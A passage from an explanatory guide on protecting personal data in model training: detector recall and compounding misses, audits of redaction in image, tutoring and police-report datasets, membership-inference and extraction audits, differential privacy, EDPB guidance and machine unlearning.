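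| Recall per name | Documents with 3 names that leak | Documents with 20 names that leak |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 9% | 46% |
| 99% | 3% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 0.3% | 2% |

To keep the share of longer documents with a leak below 5%, the detector would need a recall of about 99.75% per name. In practice, misses are correlated, because a detector that fails on an unusual surname will probably fail on it throughout the document. The misses therefore cluster in fewer documents than the formula predicts, and those documents leak the same person's name repeatedly.

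The effect also makes scores hard to compare. A vendor that measures recall per name and a researcher who counts documents that still leak personal data can report very different numbers for the same tool.

### Faces in CommonPool

DataComp CommonPool is a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images gathered from the web for training image models. A program called SCRFD marked faces in the images, and the download software blurs them unless the user turns blurring off. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) measured how many images with faces this process missed.

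The researchers ran a second detector, Amazon's Rekognition, on 100,000 random images. In 1,445 of these, it reported a face where SCRFD had marked none. The researchers checked all 1,445 and found real human faces in 854. Another 357 showed drawings or cartoons, and 234 were false alarms. The second detector made the audit practical by reducing the number of images people had to check from 100,000 to 1,445.

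At that rate, the full collection would contain about 109 million images with real, unblurred faces (95% confidence interval: 100 to 119 million). The count leaves out faces that both detectors missed, so the true number is probably higher. But 21.4% of the links that Hong and colleagues tried in April 2025 no longer worked, so some of those images are unavailable. Most of the missed faces were very small, under 400 square pixels, and would be hard to recognize. Still, 52 of the 854 images came with a name, and 48 showed children.

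Blurring faces leaves other personal data in the same files. Hong and colleagues found full names and precise coordinates in the metadata that cameras attach to photographs, and résumés, passports and credit cards among the images. When they extracted the text inside 12.8 million images, Presidio flagged names in 3.3 million of them, compared with 1.3 million of the captions. Many of the flags were false, but a scanner that reads only captions would miss the documents. Similarly, a scanner that reads only the text of support tickets would miss any personal data in the screenshots that customers often attach.

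### Names in tutoring transcripts

A US tutoring platform used Presidio and some rules of its own to redact 1,000 transcripts of math lessons before sharing them with researchers. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the redactions without the originals, which the platform could not release. A language model received each message with those around it and checked whether each redaction had covered real personal data and whether the platform's system had missed any. Three researchers reviewed the model's work on 100 transcripts and revised its instructions until they had resolved at least 95% of the problems they found. The model was then run on all 1,000 transcripts.

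It found 201 messages that still contained personal data, including 159 missed names. The repaired dataset, MathEd-PII, contains 1,424 names, so the platform's system had missed about 11% of the known names. The true share could be higher, because nobody read all 115,620 messages and the language model may have missed names too.

Small differences in capitalization and punctuation affected whether Presidio detected a name. In examples that Zhou and colleagues wrote to imitate the real failures, it detected "hey Olivia" but not "hey olivia", and "Hi Alex" only when a comma followed.

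### Police reports and the strict measure

California requires prosecutors to make their first charging decision from a police report with names, race and skin color removed. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, tested bc2, a tool they had built for this purpose. Prosecutors used it on at least 119,030 cases in 2025. bc2 uses a language model, GPT-4.1, to copy the report's narrative with placeholders for the protected details. Because the model can also invent or alter text, bc2 compares the result with the original and tries again if too much else has changed.

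The test used 1,067 narratives from 88 jurisdictions, each at least 250 words long and without visible earlier redactions. A narrative failed if even one required item remained, so a single name left in 10,000 words counted as a failure. By this measure, bc2 failed on 3.3% of narratives. For comparison with general redaction tools, Walia and colleagues counted only names:

| Tool | Narratives with at least one missed name |
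|---|---|
| Presidio | 71.3% |
| Privacy Filter | 66.6% |
| GABRIEL, an OpenAI tool, running on GPT-5.4 | 22.8% |
| bc2 | 2.1% |

Compounding explains much of the difference between Privacy Filter's 66.6% and its 98% recall on OpenAI's benchmark. If every narrative contained 20 names and the misses were independent, a recall of about 95% per name would be enough to leave at least one name undetected in roughly two-thirds of narratives.

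Walia and colleagues used a more capable model, GPT-5.5, as a critic to search the redacted text for missed items, because people would have taken too long to reread every narrative for each tool and version. The critic also makes mistakes and may miss the same items as the model it checks. A person therefore labeled a random sample of documents, and the researchers used the disagreements to correct the critic's totals. For example, if the critic fails 8% of all narratives, but fails 3 percentage points more of the sample than the person does, the corrected estimate of the failure rate is 5%. The actual method also gives more weight to document types that are underrepresented in the sample.

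That sample gives very little evidence about how often the critic overlooks a real leak. The person labeled 103 documents, but only 25 had at least 250 words, as the documents in the test did. At a failure rate of 3.3%, 25 documents would contain less than one failure on average. The critic seems strict about what counts as a leak. It sometimes counted a person's height or the name of a highway, although bc2 is not supposed to remove either.

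The comparison also favors bc2 because its developers ran it and had already used the same narratives to find and fix bc2's errors. For example, they made it remove abbreviations such as "W/F", for a white woman. The fixes cut failures from 30.0% to 6.7% on a broader measure that includes locations, and Walia and colleagues acknowledge that the final estimates may be too low. Privacy Filter was not adjusted using these narratives. It also targets private people, so it may have left in some police officers' names by design. These differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 2.1% and 66.6%, but bc2 would probably do somewhat worse on reports its developers had never seen.

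Prosecutors' offices reported incomplete redaction in 0.698% of the reports that bc2 processed. The figure includes only cases that a prosecutor noticed and recorded, so it is probably an undercount.

### Removing too much

Detectors also remove text that they should keep. In the tutoring transcripts, the reviewing model labeled at least one redaction as a mistake in 65% of the messages that had redactions. Many of these mistakes involved numbers, and a student's working is of little use to a researcher without the answer. In one message, the platform's system had apparently mistaken the decimals of 1335.8571 for a driver's license number.

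Zhou and colleagues then ran several detectors on the repaired dataset. Presidio wrongly flagged 3,386 dates as personal data, although the dataset contained only three dates that were, and its overall precision was 25%. The researchers told Google's Gemini 3 Pro whether each message came from a mathematical passage. It wrongly flagged 16 dates and reached an overall precision of 89%. Overall recall was similar, at 76% for Gemini and 75% for Presidio, but within the mathematical passages Gemini found only 62% of the personal data, compared with 72% for Presidio. A language model also helped label the dataset, which may give language models an advantage on it.

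Over-redaction has caused problems in practice. In Monterey County, prosecutors abandoned 418 race-blind reviews because the redacted narrative was hard to read, and 297 because it still contained information about race.

Privacy Filter arguably removes too much even in the example OpenAI chose for its announcement. In an email about a product launch, the model masks the sender's name and phone number, but also the launch date and the project file number. The date is the point of the email, and neither it nor the file number obviously identifies a private person.

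In support tickets, a software version such as 10.0.2.15 has the same form as an internet address, and an order number can look like an account number. If a detector masks these details, an assistant trained on the tickets will have few complete examples to learn from. It may also learn to write placeholders in its replies. A team can measure how often harmless details are masked by having people mark both harmless and personal details in a sample of tickets, then counting how many of the harmless ones the detector leaves intact.

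### Choosing what to put in place of a detail

After the detector finds Dana's name and number, the company can mask them, replace them with consistent pseudonyms, substitute invented details, or remove the ticket from the dataset.

| Correction | Result for Dana's ticket | What it preserves | What can still identify her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | "hi its [NAME]", "call me on [PHONE]" | The sentence and the type of each detail | The rest of the text, such as an unusual complaint |
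| Consistent pseudonym | "hi its [CUSTOMER 12]", here and in her other tickets | The link between one person's records | Her combined history, or a key that reverses the pseudonym |
| Synthetic replacement | "hi its maria", with an invented number | Natural wording and formats | The rest of the text, and any real detail the detector missed |
| Drop the record | No ticket | Only the other records | Copies of the ticket, or other tickets that mention her |

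Masking is the usual default. Presidio replaces each detail with a label for its type unless the user chooses otherwise. Masked text is enough to teach an assistant how a typical ticket reads, but a conversation between several people can become impossible to follow when every name has the same label. Consistent pseudonyms solve this problem. The bc2 tool keeps a list of the people it has already replaced, so "[Victim 3]" refers to the same person across all the documents in a case.

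Pseudonyms are useful because they link a person's records, but those linked records can also identify the person. One ticket may reveal little about "[CUSTOMER 12]", but 30 of them might give her town, her employer and the week of her wedding. Pseudonyms can also be reversible. Microsoft notes in a guide for its Fabric data platform that anyone who keeps the linking key can restore the original data. Someone can reverse a plain hash of a phone number without a key, because there are only ten billion possible ten-digit numbers and a computer that tries a billion hashes a second can test them all in ten seconds. This is why the hashed numbers in the assistant's log need a secret key.

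Synthetic replacement hides the names a detector misses better than masking does. Any name left in a masked dataset is obviously real, but a reader can't easily pick it out among invented names. This offers less protection against memorization, since a model can learn a missed phone number just as well when fake numbers surround it. An invented phone number may also belong to someone, so it is safer to use numbers reserved for fiction.

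Dropping records removes details that no detector would recognize, but it can discard most of a dataset. The tutoring platform's system had redacted something in only 4% of the messages, but those messages were spread over 786 of the 1,000 sessions. Dropping every affected session would leave 214, and false alarms would cause many of the losses. Hong and colleagues mention that removing some personal data may also lead a model to memorize more of what is left.

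Even perfect redaction leaves clues in the surrounding text. Walia and colleagues measured this for race in 1,445 reports. They had a language model rate the clues in each report, such as names, neighborhoods and clothing, and trained a simple statistical model to predict from these ratings whether the arrested person was non-White. They then withheld the clues that redaction would remove. The score is the chance that the statistical model ranks a non-White person above a White person from the same county, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

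| Information available | Score |
|---|---|
| Full report | 0.821 |
| After removing what California requires | 0.702 |
| After also removing locations, hair and eye color | 0.627 |
| Basic facts only, such as the alleged offense and county demographics | 0.529 |

A tool that followed California's rules perfectly would therefore still leave a good deal of information about race in the report. Better recall would not fix this, because that information is not on the list of things to remove. A company redacting support tickets must likewise decide whether its list should include job titles, towns or rare medical conditions.

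### Removing duplicates

Models are more likely to memorize passages that are repeated in their training data, so removing duplicates reduces memorization. It also gives the detector fewer chances to miss personal data. Email replies usually quote earlier messages, so a phone number might appear five times in one thread. If the detector catches each copy independently with probability 0.97, the chance that it misses at least one is 14%. Removing the quoted copies reduces that chance to 3%.

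Exact duplicates are easy to find because identical texts have identical hashes. Finding near-duplicates, such as the same complaint with a different greeting, requires counting how many short runs of words two texts share. This step is worth repeating after redaction, since two tickets that differed only in the customer's name may now be identical.

Software that looks for duplicates by comparing image addresses cannot catch copies hosted on different sites, because each site gives the image a new address. CommonPool's curators removed duplicates from their list of image addresses and captions, but Hong and colleagues still found that 20 of the 168 résumés they had matched to real people were duplicated across image-hosting sites.

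Deduplication also doesn't help when a customer signs 40 different tickets with the same phone number, because no two of the tickets match. But once the detector has found the number in one ticket, an exact search will find it in the other 39, including those the detector missed because no nearby text identified it as a phone number.

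## Measuring what a trained model reveals about its training data

Cleaning the tickets reduces the personal data in the next model's training set, but detectors miss some of that data. The current assistant was also trained on uncleaned tickets. The company therefore has to test the model as well as the data. An automated audit attacks the model as an outsider might and counts how often it succeeds. It may try to make the model repeat its training text (extraction), judge whether a given record was in the training data (membership inference), or reconstruct a typical input for one of the model's categories (model inversion).

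### Extracting training text

The simplest extraction test gives the model the beginning of a training record and checks whether it produces the rest. In *PrivacyGuard*, Melis, Grange and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Pythia-12B, an open language model whose training data included emails from the energy company Enron. They prompted it with the first 50 tokens of 10,000 emails and compared its output with the next 50. When the model always chose its most likely next token, it reproduced the true continuation in 4.9% of cases, or about 6.5% counting near matches.

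As with the leaked phone number, a single attempt can miss a memorized passage. An auditor can calculate the probability p that one attempt succeeds by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to each token of the true continuation, which avoids generating thousands of replies. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At p = 1%, a user needs 69 attempts for an even chance of success and 299 for a 95% chance.

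When Pythia sampled each token from its 40 most likely options, a single reply contained the true continuation for 2% of the emails, but for 6.8% the probability of producing it was above 1% per attempt. A one-attempt test would therefore have missed most of the emails that a user could extract by trying repeatedly. These rates count any memorized passage, whether or not it contains personal data, and apply only when the user already knows how the email begins.

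### Membership inference by likelihood ratio

A model can reveal that a record was in its training data without repeating any of it. This matters when membership is itself sensitive, as with a model trained on one clinic's patients. The clue is that models tend to predict their training records better than new ones. But good prediction alone proves little, because any model finds "thanks for your help" easy to predict. The likelihood-ratio attack, known as LiRA, allows for how easy each record is:

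1. The auditor trains several reference models in the same way as the target model, each on a random half of the available records. About half of the reference models will have seen any given record.
2. For one record, the auditor scores how well each reference model predicts it.
3. The auditor fits one bell curve to the scores from models that saw the record and another to the scores from models that did not.
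4. The auditor scores the target model on the same record and divides the height of the first curve at that score by the height of the second. A high ratio suggests that the record was in the training data.

In one hypothetical case, models trained on Dana's ticket score 3 on average, other models score 1 on average, and both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the target model scores 3, the likelihood ratio is e², so that score is about 7.4 times as likely if the model was trained on her ticket as if it wasn't.

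Melis and colleagues demonstrated the attack on eight small image classifiers, each trained on half of a set of 50,000 images. They used one as the target and the other seven as reference models. The attack's guesses were right 57.4% of the time. A version that takes less computation, using only reference models not trained on the record, was right 52.4% of the time.

### Why average accuracy misleads

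An attack with accuracy this close to 50%, the rate expected from random guessing, can still expose individual people. Suppose an auditor tests 10,000 customers whose tickets were in the training data and 10,000 whose tickets were not. An attack that identifies 200 of the first group with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else exposes those 200 people, even though its overall accuracy is only 50.5%.

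Auditors therefore set the attack's threshold so high that it almost never flags a non-member, then report the share of members it still finds. This is the true-positive rate (another name for recall) at a fixed false-positive rate, often 0.1%. In the example, the true-positive rate is 2%. Many papers also report the AUC, the chance that the attack scores a random member above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Like accuracy, the AUC is an average, so it can hide a few badly exposed people.

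The true-positive rate is also an average over records. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026), in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, cite an experiment in which the attack found 4% of the training records at a 0.1% false-positive rate, but found the most exposed record 99.9% of the time.

How much an attacker learns from a flag depends on what share of the people tested were in the training data, just as the secret scanner's precision depended on how many tickets held secrets. With a 2% true-positive rate and a 0.1% false-positive rate, 95% of flags are correct if half of the people tested were in the training data, but only 17% are correct if 1 in 100 were.

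### Differential privacy and the limit on an attacker

A test measures what one attack achieved. Differential privacy limits what any attack can achieve. It is a property of the training procedure, which has to include randomness, usually as added noise. Let D be a dataset, D′ the same dataset without one person's data, and M(D) the model that training on D produces. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair in either order and every set S of possible models,

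Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

One person's data can therefore multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection.

The limit on an attacker follows directly. Whatever the method, the attacker looks at the model and decides whether Dana's data was in the training set. Let S be the set of all models for which the attacker would answer yes. If her data was there, the chance of a yes is Pr[M(D) ∈ S], which is the true-positive rate. If it was not, the chance is Pr[M(D′) ∈ S], the false-positive rate. Substituting these into the definition gives

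true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

| ε | e^ε | Highest true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate (δ negligible) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 3 | 20 | 2% |
| 8 | 2,981 | Almost no limit |

Epsilon also limits how confident an attacker can become that someone's data was in the training set. At ε = 1, an attacker who initially thought there was a 1% chance that Dana's data was included can raise that estimate to at most 2.67%, and one who started at 50% can reach at most about 73%. Brännvall and colleagues report that values below 1 are considered reasonable under NIST's guidance, but that many real deployments have used values between 1 and 20.

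The guarantee also depends on what counts as one person's data. If it covers each ticket separately and Dana has sent 40, the factors multiply, so in the worst case ε = 1 for each ticket becomes ε = 40 for her.

### Turning the limit into an audit

An auditor can rearrange the inequality to infer ε from an attack's results:

ε ≥ ln((true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate)

An attack with a 2% true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate flags members 20 times as often as non-members. If δ is negligible, ε must be at least ln 20, or about 3. If the developers had promised ε = 1, their code or their calculation contains a mistake. The true ε lies between the audit's minimum, which a stronger attack might raise, and the maximum given by a differential-privacy guarantee.

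This calculation ignores sampling error. A false-positive rate of 0.1% on 1,000 non-members is a single false alarm. With three false alarms, the same calculation would give an ε of at least 1.9.

The probabilities in the definition describe the results of repeating the training many times, with and without one person's data. Few teams can afford that for a large model. Melis and colleagues describe a method by Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski that needs only one training run. The auditor writes artificial records, called canaries, and flips a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data. The company could, for example, write 100 fake tickets with invented phone numbers. After training, the auditor guesses which canaries were in the training data. Each canary has its own coin flip, so one run provides 100 trials.

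If δ is zero, the auditor can't reliably guess better than a biased coin that comes up right with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 1), which is 73% at ε = 1. An auditor who gets 90 of the 100 right can conclude with 95% confidence that ε is at least about 1.6. The auditor can often raise this minimum by skipping the canaries that are hardest to judge, but too few guesses make the result uncertain.

Brännvall and colleagues note that audits based on a single run give looser lower bounds than audits based on many. Single-run audits also depend on the assumption that the real records most at risk behave like the canaries.

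### What PrivacyGuard reports

PrivacyGuard, which Meta released as open-source software in October 2025, automates these tests. One part runs the attacks. Another uses the results to calculate accuracy, AUC, extraction rates and an "empirical epsilon", the ε that the attack implies. It also computes 95% confidence intervals for the membership results and can combine the metrics in a summary report card. Because the two parts are separate, a team can try a new threshold without repeating a compute-intensive attack.

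For the image classifier, the attack with 57.4% accuracy flagged members about 11 times as often as non-members at the threshold where it found 1% of the members. The accuracy figure doesn't show this ratio, which corresponds to an empirical epsilon of 2.37.

The final empirical epsilon can also be misleading. In its standard analysis, PrivacyGuard takes the upper end of the confidence interval at whichever threshold gives the highest value. This suits a team that wants to avoid missing a leak, but the result is not a proven minimum for epsilon. When Melis and colleagues ran a different attack, which needs fewer reference models, the interval at one threshold ran from −0.75 to 1.76. Reporting only the upper figure would hide the possibility that the attack had found nothing.

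### Model inversion and a composite score

Model inversion works backwards from a category to an input. In one common version, a program generates an image, checks how strongly the target model assigns it to a category such as "tank", and adjusts the image to raise that score. A second model, trained on other photographs, keeps the image realistic. The result is a typical member of the category, not usually a copy of one training image. The privacy risk is greatest when each category is a person, because the result then resembles that person's face.

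Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline*, built a system that runs such attacks on image classifiers for military use. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, describes each reconstructed image. The system then calculates four percentages, and higher values mean more leakage:

- Quality loss is how often a separately trained classifier puts the reconstructed images in the right category.
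- Feature loss is how often the written descriptions point to the right category.
- Label loss is how often a vision-language model picks the right category name for the images.
- Model stealing loss is how accurately a copycat model, trained further on the reconstructed images, classifies the original training data.

The system averages the four into one score. It rates the model as low risk below 55%, medium risk from 55% to 65%, and high risk above 65%.

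Averaging can hide a high value, as it did for a classifier of military vehicles. The classifier's quality loss was 100%, the maximum, but the other three values were between 14% and 26%. The average was 40.94%, so the system rated the model as low risk. The 100% was probably too high, because the system had kept only images that the target model already classified correctly. The values based on descriptions and labels may have been too low, because general-purpose vision-language models are poor at telling similar vehicles apart.

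The score also changes with the attack. VGG16, a classifier of everyday objects, scored about 69% (high risk) under one attack and 60.72% (medium risk) under another. The second attack took 48 hours and did better on quality loss and model stealing loss. Its composite score was lower only because it did worse on the measures that rely on vision-language models, chiefly label loss.

None of the four measures compares a reconstructed image with the real training images. The score is therefore a better guide to whether an outsider could work out what the model does than to whether the model reveals a particular person's picture. Even tests aimed at faces can mistake failed reconstructions for successes. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (2025) examined 27 attack setups in which a second classifier judged whether the reconstruction had succeeded. The classifier counted up to 99% of failed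 reconstructions as successes because they fooled it without capturing the person's appearance.

### Results for large language models

Training reference models takes so much compute that most researchers have tested language models with weaker attacks. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the stronger likelihood-ratio attack works on language models by training more than 4,000 reference models. The models had 10 million to 1 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

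The attack worked, but not well. When the models had seen each training text once, as is common in large training runs, the AUC stayed below 0.7. The AUC did not rise steadily with model size, and the largest model had one of the lowest values, 0.553. Repeating the training texts clearly raised the AUC. A 44-million-parameter model had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass through a dataset and 0.744 after two passes through half of it. A company that fine-tunes a model with several passes over its tickets probably faces a higher risk than the single-pass figures indicate.

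Brännvall and colleagues cite a test by Mattern and colleagues of an attack on a fine-tuned language model. At a 1% false-positive rate, the attack found 18.9% of the training records when the auditors trained the reference model on text from the same source, and 4.9% when they used similar text from elsewhere. The company can run the stronger test because it has its own tickets.

Newer attacks are not much better than earlier ones at detecting what ordinary language models were trained on. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) compared 18 methods on open models at several stages of training, and the best reached an AUC of 0.68. Curated mathematical text was much easier to detect than any other kind of data.

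Some earlier papers reported AUCs of around 0.8, but many of them took their non-members from text written after the model's training ended. An attack could then succeed by recognizing newer topics. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CheckMIABench* that "blind" methods, which never use the model, can beat published attacks on such benchmarks. They avoid the problem by testing a copy of the model saved partway through training. Text used in training before that point counts as members and text used afterward as non-members, so both come from the same source.

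The highest recent figures are for diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in gaps instead of writing from left to right. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the best attacks had an average AUC of about 0.88. One attack found 4% to 18% of the training records at a 0.1% false-positive rate, depending on the type of text. By the earlier formula, these rates imply an ε of at least 3.7 to 5.2. The results may not apply to ordinary chatbots, because the attack uses information specific to diffusion models.

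Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily the membership attack identified a text and how easily they could extract it, so a low membership score does not justify skipping the extraction test.

### When an attack finds nothing

If an attack fails, the model may be safe or the attack may have been too weak. Brännvall and colleagues argue that auditors should treat an attack as a measuring instrument and establish what it can detect before relying on a negative result. In one of their experiments, an attack using 64 reference models found 12.9% of the training records at a 1% false-positive rate. With eight reference models against the same target, it found 9.2% or 2.7%, depending on a statistical setting.

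Brännvall and colleagues distinguish three kinds of evidence about whether a model leaks its training data. Formal evidence is a mathematical guarantee, such as differential privacy, that holds against any attack if the developers have implemented it correctly. Empirical evidence comes from running attacks on the model. Indirect evidence includes records of how a team built the model and simple warning signs, such as much better performance on training data than on new data. A large gap is evidence of leakage, but a small one doesn't rule it out. Because indirect evidence is easy to collect, they suggest using it to decide how much testing a model needs. They leave open whether it could be enough on its own, for example for a hospital's statistical model with only a few coefficients.

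A test's detection limit is the smallest leak it can reliably find. Suppose an attack wrongly flags one record in 1,000 and an auditor runs it on 1,000 training records. One flag is expected by chance even if the model leaks nothing. Two or three could also easily be chance, so the auditor needs at least four to conclude that the model leaks. If the attack catches every record that leaks, four leaking records among the 1,000 are enough. But those 1,000 may be only a sample of the training data, and a sample may happen to contain few of the leaking records. For a 95% chance of getting four flags from such a sample, about 0.67% of the training data must leak, or about seven records per 1,000 on average.

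| Training records sampled | Flags needed | Smallest leaking share found reliably | Average number of leaking records in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.67% | 7 |
| 10,000 | 16 | 0.13% | 13 |
| 100,000 | 118 | 0.036% | 36 |

A bigger test can detect a smaller percentage, but that percentage represents more people. The smallest detectable percentage is also much higher if the attack catches only some of the leaking records. If it catches one in ten, about 6.8% of the training data must leak before a test of 1,000 records finds the problem reliably. The auditor can't know the attack's success rate without trying the attack on known cases, such as canaries.

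Drawing a conclusion about one person is even harder. Suppose Dana asks the company to erase her data after it has released the model. An earlier test that found no leak across 1,000 tickets is weak evidence about hers, particularly if her complaint was unusual. The company could train 20 new models that include her ticket and attack each one, but even if every attack failed, the true success rate against her could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. If the company has already deleted the training data, it can't run this test.

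Brännvall and colleagues want auditors to validate each test on cases with known leakage, fix the procedure in advance, and report the detection limit and the results for the most exposed records. Their position paper does not evaluate any test, and they concede that an attack validated on one model and dataset may perform differently on another. Even so, the arithmetic behind the detection limit is hard to dispute, and a report of "no leakage found" means little unless it states that limit.

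### What European regulators ask for

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, does not apply to anonymous data, so companies have a strong reason to claim that their models are anonymous. In *Opinion 28/2024* (2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, set out how to judge such claims. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data directly from the model, or of obtaining it through queries, is "insignificant" for every person in the training data. Authorities should consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use, and they may expect more testing of a public model than of one that only employees can access.

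The EDPB lists membership inference, model inversion and the repetition of training data among the attacks a company could test for. It warns that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks the test covered. Companies should record who tested the model, when, how and with what results. If an authority can't confirm from this evidence that the protective measures worked, it may find that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

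The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) add more detail but are still a draft. The consultation ran until 30 October, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's guide, *Schrödinger's data* (2026). Under the draft's three criteria, data can safely count as anonymous if nobody can isolate one person's record in it, link it to other data about that person, or infer something specific and meaningful about them. If the data fails any of these criteria, the company has to investigate further before it can call the data anonymous.

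The main concern with models is what can be inferred from them about a person. To check whether an inference depends on that person's data, the draft suggests comparing two versions of the model, one trained with the data and one without. If both versions lead to the same conclusion about the person, the conclusion comes from general patterns and does not count against the model. Differential privacy is based on the same comparison.

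An attack can count as successful under the draft even if it works against only one person, as long as the attacker can be confident of the result. In the EDPB's example, someone infers the salaries of all the employees in a large organization but gets only one right and can't tell which, so the attack does not count. This is also a reason to measure attacks at a very low false-positive rate, where a positive result is more likely to be right.

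The draft tells companies to document their tests and recommends reassessing the risk periodically as attacks improve. As Brännvall and colleagues point out, it doesn't explain how to design a test or what the test must be able to detect. The draft requires the risk to be insignificant for each customer, but a company could test 1,000 tickets, find nothing and document the result properly while missing several exposed customers.

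## Correcting a model that has memorized personal data

Suppose Dana asks the company to erase her data, and a test shows that the assistant can repeat her phone number. Deleting her tickets leaves the number in the model's weights, where no one can find and remove it. The company can retrain the model without her tickets, retrain it in a way that limits how much any one ticket can affect it, or adjust the existing weights until the assistant stops repeating the number. Retraining is more reliable than adjusting the weights, but usually more expensive. Adjusting the weights can take minutes, but it is much harder to tell whether it worked.

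### Retraining without the records

Retraining without the record works because a model can't memorize data it has never seen. For the support assistant, the company only has to repeat the fine-tuning, starting from the base model it downloaded. But if the number came from the base model's own training data, the supplier would have to repeat the original training, which can take weeks or months.

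Retraining removes only the copies the company has found. If another customer's ticket quotes Dana's number, the new model can learn it from there.

Sharded training makes each deletion cheaper. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed it in *Machine Unlearning* (2021) under the name SISA, for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated". It works like this:

1. The company divides its records into shards, say 20, and puts each record in only one of them.
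2. It trains a separate model on each shard. It adds the shard's data in slices and saves a copy of the model before each new slice.
3. To answer a request, it combines the outputs of the 20 models, for example by a vote.
4. To delete a record, it goes back to the copy saved before that record's slice and retrains that one model from there.

With 20 equal shards, a single deletion requires repeating at most 5% of the training. The saving in computation shrinks quickly as requests accumulate, because they fall in different shards. The probability that a given shard contains none of the records deleted in k random requests is 0.95^k, so the expected number of shards to retrain is 20 × (1 − 0.95^k).

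| Deletions handled together | Shards to retrain, on average | Share of full training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 8 | 40% |
| 50 | 18 | 92% |

Handling 50 deletions together saves the company almost no compute compared with retraining everything. Handling them one at a time would take two and a half times as much compute as a full training run. The company should also keep each customer's tickets in one shard. If Dana's 40 tickets were scattered at random, erasing her data alone would mean retraining about 17 of the 20 models.

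Each model learns from only a twentieth of the data, so it may handle rare problems badly. Taking a vote is easy when the models sort tickets into categories, but a chatbot would have to run all 20 models for every token it writes, which few companies would accept.

### Removing one person's data can expose another's

Even exact retraining can harm the people whose data remains. In *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022), Carlini, Papernot and colleagues ran the likelihood-ratio attack from the previous section on models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small labeled photographs. They then removed the 5,000 images that the attack identified most easily and trained new models on the rest.

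Before the removal, the attack identified 1.5% of all the training images at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, but only 0.1% of the 45,000 safer ones. Removing the more exposed images should therefore have made the dataset about 15 times safer. On the new models, however, the attack identified 0.6% of the remaining images, an improvement that Carlini and colleagues put at roughly twofold. The removal had made the remaining images easier to identify, raising their risk sixfold.

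Removing the most exposed images probably puts others at risk because a record stands out only in comparison with similar ones, so the next strangest become conspicuous once the strangest are gone. Chance does not explain the effect, since 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed images were the same when the researchers measured the risk again with a separate set of 100,000 models. The smaller dataset doesn't explain it either, since removing 5,000 random images left the attack's success nearly unchanged. The effect is also local. For ten images whose risk had risen sharply, removing 25 well-chosen images for each produced more than half of the increase.

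An attacker who controls several customer accounts could therefore ask the company to erase them to make another customer's data easier to detect.

Retraining a language model without the personal data it leaked can also cause it to leak other personal data. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted email addresses from the Enron collection into Wikipedia text, each address once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the result. They prompted the model with 25,000 short snippets of web text, took every address it produced out of the training text, and fine-tuned the base model again. The same prompts then produced different addresses. The prompts stopped producing addresses after four rounds of removal, but other prompts might still have extracted more.

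Two training runs on identical data can also leak different addresses. To account for this, Borkar and colleagues trained five more models without removing anything. The models trained after a removal still leaked more addresses than these five did. The original model could already predict the newly leaked addresses easily, so they had probably been close to leaking from the start.

Adding data had a similar effect. A model trained on half of the addresses leaked 57 of them, and a model trained on all of them leaked 283. Part of the increase came from addresses that had been in the training data all along, which leaked up to about 7.5 times as often after new ones were added. A privacy test is therefore valid only for the dataset the model was trained on. After erasing Dana's tickets and retraining, the company has to test again for everyone else.

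### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy avoids the onion problem because its limit applies to every record, whatever else is in the dataset. The standard method is DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues described in 2016. It changes each step of training:

1. For each ticket in the batch, compute the gradient, which is the change to the weights that this ticket calls for.
2. If a gradient is longer than a limit C, shrink it to length C. This is clipping.
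3. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise in proportion to C, and divide by the number of tickets.
4. Update the weights, and add the step to a running account of the privacy spent, which gives the final ε.

For a batch of B tickets with gradients g₁ to g_B, the update follows

(1/B) × [Σ gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise with standard deviation σC]

If C is 1, an unusual ticket's gradient of length 8 is scaled down to length 1, while a routine ticket's gradient of length 0.5 is unchanged. Clipping limits how much any one ticket can contribute, and the noise hides whether that ticket was used. The amount of noise doesn't depend on the batch size, so its effect on the average is 100 times smaller with 10,000 tickets than with 100. Private training therefore needs very large batches and a lot of computation.

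The method also reduces accuracy, mostly on rare cases, because it keeps the model from learning patterns that appear in only a few records. Carlini and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that for some kinds of data, a model can't be highly accurate without memorizing. A support assistant trained this way would probably handle password resets well but do worse on a fault that only three customers have reported.

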